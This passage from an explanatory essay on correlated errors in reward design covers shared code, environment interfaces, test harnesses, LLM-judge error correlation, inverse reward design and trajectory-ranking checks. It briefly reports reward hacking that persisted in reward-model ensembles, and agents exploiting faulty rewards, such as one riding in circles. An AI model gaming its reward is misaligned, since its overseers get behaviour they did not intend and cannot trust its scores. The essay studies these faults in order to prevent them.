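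Changing the programming language made little difference to these failures. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. Each set of 419 falls within the 429 inputs that caused coincident failures overall, so at least 399 inputs caused them in every language.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost on a straight line, that circle is far larger than needed to enclose them. Another fault, like the cosine error of 1986, involved two ways of comparing angles that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the supplied comparison function.

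Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. They also list shared training data as a possible confound, since the models may have learned the geometric shortcut from the same texts. Shape of Code's blog post on the experiment, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, notes that people often suspect that the shared specification causes common mistakes, but its author knows of no published study that has tested this. A test would have to give different programmers different specifications of the same task.

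Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, come closest to ranking several causes. They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles. They then combined the programs in groups of three and calculated the benefit of majority voting as a fraction of what it would be if the programs failed independently.

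| What varied within the group | All three programs the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, but even mixed groups achieved less than half the benefit. Some of the shortfall probably comes from difficult tests. Nogueira and colleagues assume that a program is equally likely to fail any test, so failures that coincide because a test is hard count as dependence. They analysed ordinary and extreme inputs separately, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

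The ranking also depends on which prompts and models the study compared. The prompts asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution, so they differed much less than two textbooks might. Changing the model changes the training data, the developer and the model's ability all at once, so the result shows that the combination matters but not which part of it does.

Studies of models answering questions disagree about whether a common origin makes errors more correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among models that share a developer or an architecture, and among more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds no clear difference between models from the same family and others when they estimate rough quantities. Nogueira and colleagues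 found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, which contradicts the first paper's finding about accuracy.

Different measures may explain part of the disagreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often they give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20 questions, miss five of the same ones, and give the same wrong answer to four of those. Agreement is 4/5, or 80%, by the first measure and 4/35, or 11%, by the second.

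A simple way to test a suspected cause is to remove it and measure again, as the study of rough estimates also did with faulty reference answers. An audit found possible mistakes in the reference answers to 5.5% of the questions. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so faulty reference answers were not the main source of the shared error. The test does not show how much of the error came from similar training texts and how much from the questions themselves.

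### What evidence on rewards can separate

A comparison of programs from before and after the change to Gym's interface would measure the effect of the new interface together with the way users adapted to it. The change forced users to edit their old programs, and the simplest edit merged termination and truncation again.

Existing experiments show that mishandling time limits can do harm, but not how many designers' programs had this fault or how many the new interface corrected. Pardo and colleagues changed how a single program handled time limits and kept the rest fixed. *Learning to Locomote* also reports significant improvements from such a change, especially for the Ant and the Half Cheetah, which reach the time limit more readily.

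Other defaults can change when users switch libraries. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, trained agents on 56 Atari games using five libraries' versions of PPO. Baselines used Gym, which by default allowed more than 108,000 frames per episode. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL used Gymnasium, which ended episodes at 108,000.

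The scores of these three libraries differed significantly in nine games. Giving Baselines the same limit as the others removed the difference in three of them:

| Game | Baselines, original limit | Baselines, 108,000 frames | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | 881,192 | 946,388 |
| Double Dunk | −13.4 | −3.0 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| Tennis | −14.2 | −3.9 | −4.2 | −4.2 |

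Someone who compared scores before and after a move from Gym to Gymnasium could easily mistake an effect of the frame limit for an effect of the new termination signal. Hundal and colleagues avoided this by changing only the frame limit. They also tested two other differences in how the libraries process neural network updates, and neither explained the gaps.

The choice of library can have much larger effects. Agents trained with three of the five libraries beat a professional human tester's score in half of their runs, while those trained with the other two did so in less than 15%. When Hundal and colleagues repeated part of an earlier study with a different library, two of the three conclusions they tested changed. They identified 23 papers that had assumed such libraries were interchangeable. Most of this evidence concerns learning rather than reward bugs, but it complicates the study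 of rewards because a library may cause all the agents trained with it to perform badly even when every team wrote its reward correctly.

Researchers can also train the same algorithm on the old and corrected versions of a benchmark and compare the results. But version 5 of the Humanoid environment changed the health bonus, the contact penalty and the observations together, so if agents learn faster on it, researchers cannot tell which change helped. They also cannot compare returns directly, because the reward has changed.

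A cleaner test would start with version 5 and restore one old fault at a time. Researchers would then score every agent with the corrected reward and with a separate measure, such as distance walked without falling.

Test harnesses are easier to compare because researchers can run several checkers on the same stored answers, so any difference in the verdicts must come from the checkers or their settings. Xin and Huang and colleagues made such comparisons, so the errors of answer checkers are better measured than those of most other inputs. Measuring how these errors affect a model still requires separate training runs.

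Comparing designers with different training is harder. The 30 practitioners in Booth and colleagues' experiment had different backgrounds, but they had chosen their own courses and careers. If those with more training had written better rewards, greater interest or more practice could have explained it. Muslimani and colleagues controlled for personal differences by testing the same 11 people with and without help, but they varied the help rather than the training.

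The driving studies don't allow a comparison either, because every team that described how it designed its reward had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of using trial and error. They also suspected that papers with incomplete descriptions tend to have worse rewards, but nobody had tested this.

### An experiment that would settle more

No published study appears to have randomly assigned course material, starter code and test harnesses to reward designers. Such an experiment could use a *crossed design*, which includes every combination of versions of the three inputs. Two versions of each input would give eight combinations.

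The researchers might recruit 160 programmers who have never studied reinforcement learning and randomly assign each a lesson, starter code and a test harness, with 20 people in each of the eight combinations. Half would take an ordinary introductory lesson, and the other half would take one of equal length that includes practice in calculating returns. The starter code would contain either a step penalty or a survival bonus. The harness would test trained agents either up to the training time limit or for ten times as long. Everyone would work alone to write rewards for the same six tasks, and could revise them after seeing the harness's results.

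To score the rewards, people who know each task would rank 12 of its trajectories before the experiment begins, giving 66 pairs. A reward makes an error when it gives the worse trajectory in a pair the higher return. Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 trajectories in Hungry Thirsty correlated highly with scores from 1,200, so a small set may be enough, but this would need to be checked for other tasks.

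The trajectories should show varied behaviour, or the comparisons may miss a bug. Muslimani and colleagues took their trajectories from agents they had partly trained on different rewards. Trajectories being compared should also have the same distribution of starting states, because otherwise potential-based shaping can change their ranking.

The results would show how much of the coincident error comes from the materials. Let θ(x, m) be the proportion of designers with material m who get comparison x wrong, and let θ̄(x) be its average over the materials. If two designers receive the same material, chosen at random, then:

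P(both err) = (E θ)² + Var θ̄(x) + E[Varₘ θ(x, m)]

The squared term is the value expected under independence. Var θ̄(x) measures how much difficulty varies between comparisons after averaging over the materials. The last term measures how much the error rate on a given comparison depends on the material.

Suppose designers get 10% of easy comparisons wrong with either starter code. On hard comparisons, they err 70% of the time with code A and 30% with code B. If half the comparisons are hard and the two codes are equally common, the average error rate is 30%, so two designers who erred independently would both be wrong 9% of the time. Two designers with the same code are both wrong 15% of the time on average. Of the six percentage points between these rates, four arise because some comparisons are harder than others, and two come from the starter code. The four points may overstate the effect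 of the task itself, because they also include faults that both codes share.

If the experiment includes all three inputs, a statistical model can divide the last term among the lesson, the code, the harness and their combinations. Combinations matter because a lesson on returns might help only people whose starter code is misleading. Randomly assigning people to groups of equal size keeps the effects of the three inputs from being confused with one another.

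Even 160 people would give only moderate precision, because six rewards by the same person are not independent results. If a person's errors have a correlation of 0.3 across tasks, the effective number of results is 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 2.4 per person, or 192 for each half of the group. If about half of the rewards are faulty, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The experiment would usually detect an effect of 15 points but could easily miss one of 5.

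The answer would also depend on the materials the researchers chose. Two similar lessons would make teaching look unimportant, and a single lesson cannot reproduce years of study. Faults in the environment interface would need a further test with trained agents, because they do not appear in the reward function. Language models could replace the human designers at much lower cost, but they have probably been trained on many of the same textbooks, so researchers could not fully control their prior teaching.

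### How the inputs compare

The evidence is strongest for shared code, because researchers can replace one piece of code and leave everything else unchanged. Stronger evidence does not make code the most important input. Teaching may reach more designers than any library, but nobody has measured how many reward bugs it causes or prevents.

For agents trained in simulated environments, the environment interface is currently the shared input with the best evidence that it matters most. Many designers use it, its faults have changed what agents learn in controlled tests, and some of those faults lasted for years. There is a similar case for the test harness in language models trained on mathematics and code. Both judgements could change if someone measured the effects of teaching or of common formulas equally well.

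The inputs also overlap. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Gymnasium's interface as the standard for many environments and includes the outline of an environment for readers to adapt. The outline treats an empty battery as a termination and reaching the step limit as a truncation. A student who copies it gets this distinction from teaching material, starter code and the interface at once.

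In the table, "M" marks something that somebody has counted, tested or documented, even in a small sample. "I" marks an inference, including estimates and calculations.

| Shared input | Designs reached | Added chance of error | Severity | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Probably most trained designers (I) | Unknown, and could be negative if courses prevent more errors than they cause (I) | Ranges from slow learning to a wrong objective (I) | Probably long, since omissions leave no trace in code (I) |
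| Formulas | 15 of 24 practitioners started from someone else's reward (M), but not always a standard formula | High when a task breaks the formula's condition (I) | An agent rode a bicycle in circles (M) | Until someone tries an unsuitable task or discount factor (I) |
| Inherited reward code | Hundreds or thousands of papers used Gymnasium's robots (I) | Near certain for exact copies of a faulty version (I) | Small for the health bonus (I), but one AntMaze mode always gave a reward of 0 (M) | The health bonus fault lasted until October 2024 (M) |
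| Environment interface | Three of four leading tutorials mishandled truncation in 2022 (M) | Unknown across all programs (I) | Large in some tasks with short training episodes (M) | A user reported the fault in RLlib in January 2026 (M) |
| Test harness | Several training libraries use math-verify (M), but the number of affected designs is unknown | Three checkers rejected an average of 14% of correct answers (M) | Rechecking rejected answers raised average accuracy by 2.3 points (M) | Flaws in SWE-bench Verified survived expert review in 2024 and remained in February 2026 (M) |

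## Common repairs, diverse designs and outside checks

Teams that rely on a faulty shared input can repair it, use different designs so that one fault does not affect them all, or compare their rewards with something the designers did not produce.

| Response | Benefit | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the shared code | One correction reaches every user who upgrades | Old scores stop being comparable, and users may have to edit their programs | Users keep an old version or their own copy, or the repair adds a new fault |
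| Use diverse designs | One error does not reach every design | Several designs to write, train and reconcile | The designs still share a source, or the task misleads everyone |
| Check from outside | It can catch an error that all the designers made | Time from people who know the task | The check relies on the designers' own assumptions |

### Standard code or separate code

Repairing a piece of code helps most when many people import it, but widespread importing reduces the benefit of diversity. Suppose 100 teams need the same piece of reward code. If each team writes its own, with a 10% chance of a fault, about ten teams will have faulty code, and rarely more than 20. If they all import a well-tested library with a 2% chance of a fault, the average drops to two faulty teams, but there is a 2% chance that all 100 are faulty.

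The better option depends on how harm grows with the number of faulty teams. If harm is proportional to that number, the library does one-fifth as much harm on average as separate code. If harm grows with the square of that number, for instance because faulty teams confirm one another's results, separate code is better. Its average harm is then 10² + 9 = 109, where 9 is the variance in the number of faulty teams, compared with 0.02 × 100² = 200 for the library.

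The speed of repair can reverse this again. A hundred teams using a library may notice its fault within a month, and one correction then fixes it for everyone who upgrades. Ten teams whose separate code has ten different faults must each find their own. If that takes six months, the harm from separate code totals 654, compared with 200 for the library.

It makes sense to standardise the parts of a system that have a right answer, such as the signal that distinguishes a finished task from an expired time limit, because separate versions mostly add separate bugs. Diverse designs are more useful where designers must judge which outcomes matter and how much risk is acceptable, because a second designer may think of something the first left out.

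### How much diversity adds

Several recent measurements of correlated errors come from panels of language models that judge the same answers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used a panel of 21 configurations that differed in model or prompt. Their errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.36, so by the formula for the effective number of designers they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between families. Since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, a large panel from one family would be worth at most about 1.9 votes, and a panel with a correlation of 0.34 throughout would be worth at most about 2.9. The mixed panel still outperformed every individual judge.

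*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) concludes that no weighting scheme can make its nine judges worth three independent ones.

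Designers have also tried varying the reward itself by training several *reward models*, networks that learn to predict which outputs people prefer. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares groups of reward models that differ in their initial training with groups that differ only in fine-tuning. Combining the models reduced reward hacking, but several hacks still occurred.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

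A team with several rewards needs a way to combine them, and one approach builds on a method for interpreting a single reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the setting they wrote it for. In the paper's example, a robot's designer has only grass and dirt paths in mind, so the reward contains no penalty for lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive through lava.

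The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If r is the written reward, θ the true one and M the training environment, then:

P(r | θ, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the expected true return of the behaviour that r produces in M, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(θ | r, M) ∝ P(r | θ, M) × P(θ)

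Suppose the designer chooses between two rewards, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across the grass. If grass is bad, the true returns are 10 for the path and 8 for the grass. If grass is harmless, they are 10 and 12. With β = 1, a designer who wants the robot off the grass writes the path reward with probability e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁸), or 0.88, while one who doesn't mind writes it with probability 0.12. The path reward therefore favors the hypothesis that grass is bad by about 7.4 to 1. It provides no evidence about lava, because neither route contains any and the probabilities are the same whatever lava is worth.

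The robot then plans cautiously by drawing several candidate rewards from the distribution and choosing the route with the best worst case. For example, if a shortcut through lava is worth 12 when lava is harmless and −88 when it isn't, and a detour is worth 9 either way, the robot takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in gridworlds by counting how often the robot entered lava, which was absent from the training maps and covered 5% of the test maps. In the simpler versions, where the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, the method reliably avoided lava. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers per cell and had no indicator for lava. The method still did better than taking the reward literally, but all the robots had much more trouble when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

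This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. The researchers give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases.

Inverse reward design could help with formulas that work only in the settings where they were first tested. In the earlier example of a ledge beside the start, the step penalty was sound for goals fewer than 16 steps away. If the designer had tested it only in small rooms, the method would treat the penalty as weak evidence of what the designer wanted on long routes. For a copied reward, though, M has to be the setting in which its original author tuned it. Using the copier's own environment as M would treat the reward as if it had been tested there.

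The method fails if the reward already produces bad behaviour in training and the designer overlooks it. For example, it would infer from participant P25's reward in the Hungry Thirsty experiment that P25 wanted an agent to stay at the water and drink forever. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model implicitly treats designers' errors as independent and identically distributed, and leave systematic errors to future work.

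### Combining rewards from different environments

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, extend this approach to several rewards. A designer usually adjusts one reward until it works in every training environment, and a change that helps in one often causes trouble in another. In their method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program combines them:

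P(θ | r₁, …, r_N) ∝ P(θ) × P(r₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(r_N | θ, M_N)

Each factor has the same form as in inverse reward design. The robot then maximises the expected reward under the resulting distribution.

Thirty people recruited online used sliders to set rewards for a robot crossing five gridworlds with different kinds of terrain. Another 60 set four weights for a robot arm that had to move near a person, a vase and a table. Everyone wrote both separate rewards and a joint one. On average, the separate rewards took 51.4% less time to write. They also produced 69.8% less *regret*, the true return lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in environments participants had not seen.

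Follow-up experiments found smaller average gains, with separate design taking 25.7% less time and producing 43.6% less regret than joint design. Separate design helped most when each gridworld contained three or four of the five terrains. With two terrains the problem was easy anyway, and with all five the designer had to weigh everything at once, as in joint design. The benefit seems to come from dividing a hard problem into easier ones. The experiments don't show that the errors in the separate rewards were independent.

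The formula nevertheless assumes that the written rewards are conditionally independent, given the true reward and the environments. Ratner and colleagues call this a reasonable simplification. But each participant wrote all of their own rewards, so any habit of theirs could affect every factor in the formula. The researchers also showed participants the behaviour to aim for, which removed mistaken ideas about what the robot should do as a source of shared error.

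### Five designers or five copies

Suppose five designers each write a reward to compare two policies, and each reward ranks the policies correctly 80% of the time. Each ranking multiplies the odds in favour of the policy it places first by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Starting from even odds, five independent rankings that agree raise the odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If all five designers copied one template, the last four rankings add no evidence, and the odds are only 4 to 1. A program that still multiplied all five factors would assign the favoured policy a 99.9% probability of being better, when the evidence supports 80%.

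A model can represent the template as a hidden variable t:

P(r₁, …, r_N | θ) = Σ P(t | θ) × P(r₁ | θ, t) × … × P(r_N | θ, t)

The sum runs over the possible states of the template. In this example there are three: the designers did not use one, they all copied one that ranks the policies correctly, or they all copied one that ranks them wrongly. Within each state the designers are independent, so multiplying is legitimate there. If a template is also right 80% of the time, the odds after five designers agree depend on how likely copying was:

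| Chance that all five copied one template | Odds that their ranking is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 to 1 |
| 1% | 143 to 1 |
| 10% | 18 to 1 |
| 50% | 5.6 to 1 |
| 100% | 4 to 1 |

Even a 1% chance of copying removes most of the apparent certainty. More agreement can weaken the evidence. With a 10% chance of copying, four designers who agree give odds of 21 to 1 that they are right, but ten give only 9 to 1. Ten independent designers would all be right only 11% of the time, so agreement among ten suggests that they copied.

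By the same reasoning, a dissenter can strengthen the case. If four designers agree and the fifth does not, they cannot all have used the same template, and the odds are 4³, or 64 to 1, compared with 18 to 1 when all five agree. This assumes that either everyone copied the template exactly or nobody did. If only some designers copied it, one dissenter is much weaker evidence.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. Most line-ups in the model are fair, but in a few the witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased in this way, and guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. If only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three.

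Such a model is hard to apply to rewards because the chance of copying is usually unknown. Records of where each reward came from would help. If three of the five designers copied template X and two copied template Y, and the templates are independent, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1.

### When the rewards disagree

Multiplying also works badly when two rewards conflict, because every candidate for the true reward then fits at least one of them poorly. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe a household robot whose owner asks for avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. Their method spreads its uncertainty over the behaviours that the two rewards favour. Ideally, the robot makes dough, which both dishes need, and then waits. In a toy kitchen environment, one reward overwhelmed the other less often with this method than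 with the alternatives, though the robot sometimes did nothing.

Following any reward in the combined distribution provably gives a true return at least as high as following the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee is useful if one of the original rewards is sound, but of little use if both have the same bug.

The robot is cautious only where the two rewards disagree. If both lead it to use soap when washing dishes, for example, it has no need to ask about soap. Krasheninnikov and colleagues concede that this may be a problem when both rewards favour the same undesirable behaviour. If two designers took a faulty term from the same template, the robot would therefore ask about other differences between their rewards but not about the fault.

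### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

No way of combining rewards can recover something that every designer left out. A check that starts from behaviour may be able to. The score that helped practitioners in the Hungry Thirsty and Lunar Lander studies is the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025 to compare a reward's ranking of trajectories with a person's. Its full formula allows for ties:

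σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person's ranking put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the true reward.

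The reward in Knox's driving example scored 0.67. Raising the crash penalty from 50 to 90 makes the risky drive tie with staying parked, which raises the score to 5 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

In the study with 11 practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues report that the coefficient increased successful reward selection by 41% in relative terms, from 65% to 93%. Each person made four choices per condition, so this corresponds to about 41 correct choices out of 44 instead of 29. Participants also rated the work as less demanding. They finished in about half the time, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

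The coefficient is reliable only if the preferences are sound. The ranking in this study came from the true objective, so the experiment shows that practitioners can use a correct ranking but does not test whether people would produce one. Muslimani and colleagues warn that preferences that don't reflect a person's real beliefs could mislead the designer. If a driving expert and the designers have both learned the convention that a good car never leaves the middle of its lane, the coefficient will make the designers' mistake look correct.

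The coefficient also depends on how many trajectories people compare. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, rising to 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which uses the coefficient to filter rewards for a racing game, found it reliable only above a certain number of preferences. Its main experiments collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, so the filter probably helped little.

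A high score can hide a serious error because every pair counts equally. With 12 trajectories, a reward that gets one of the 66 pairs wrong still scores 0.97. If the wrong pair involves the trajectory with the highest return, a trained agent may produce the behaviour that the person ranked lower. Designers should look at the pairs that disagree as well as the score.

In the Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues also assumed that the eight features in the reward were enough to express what the expert wanted. If a necessary feature is missing, the score may stay low without indicating why. As future work, they suggest a version of the score that identifies which part of a reward is faulty.

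### Whether a check shares the designers' assumptions

Many familiar checks share something with the designs they are supposed to test.

| Check | What it may share with the designers | What it would then miss |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague reads the reward code | Training and habits | A step penalty that makes early failure worthwhile |
| A second answer checker | Fixed rules for comparing answers with one reference | Correct answers in unfamiliar notation |
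| Test episodes of the usual length | The time limit used in training | A robot that dives forward on the last step |
| A benchmark score | The reference reward | Strange movement that the reference reward favours |
| New tests based on the developers' fix | Details of that fix | Wrong rejections of other correct repairs |
| People rank recorded trajectories | The situations in the recordings | Faults that appear only in other situations |

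A check can be independent in one respect and not in another. People who rank recordings may not know the code, which makes them good at catching a badly chosen weight. But the coefficient is calculated by applying the reward function directly to each recording, without using the learning program. It would not detect that the program treats a time limit as the end of the task, a fault that would show up only in a trained agent.

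One of Knox and colleagues' eight checks compares a crash with a parked car. It takes little effort and relies on few shared assumptions, but someone has to think of the right two outcomes to compare.

### Practical steps

Nobody appears to have measured how many shared bugs the following steps would catch, but each addresses a fault that earlier examples illustrate.

Designers can record where every reward term came from. A useful entry lists the source and version, the task the term was written for, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the ways an episode could end. An entry for a walking robot might read "health bonus of 1 per step, copied from Gymnasium's Ant, version 4; episodes end when the robot is unhealthy or after 1,000 steps". When the maintainers announced that unhealthy robots had been receiving the bonus, a search of these records would have found every affected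 project, including those with private copies that an upgrade would not fix. Default settings need entries too, because designers who never chose a value may not realise that other projects use the same one.

Before a team treats five matching rewards as reassurance, it can use the same records to count how many separate sources they came from. The records won't show habits that designers picked up in the same course, so the count is an upper limit on the number of independent opinions.

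Someone who has not seen the code should choose the test trajectories. The designer of the delivery robot would probably think of slow routes, quick routes and falls down the stairwell, because the reward has terms for all of them. A caretaker who works in the building might ask about a robot that waits in front of a fire exit. The caretaker should rank the trajectories before anyone calculates their returns, so that the numbers cannot influence the ranking.

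The set should also include recordings of the trained agent, since training can lead it into situations that neither person imagined. Some of these recordings should run well past the training time limit. If the agent's behaviour looks wrong, the team can replace one shared part at a time, such as the answer checker or the library's learning algorithm, and repeat the test.
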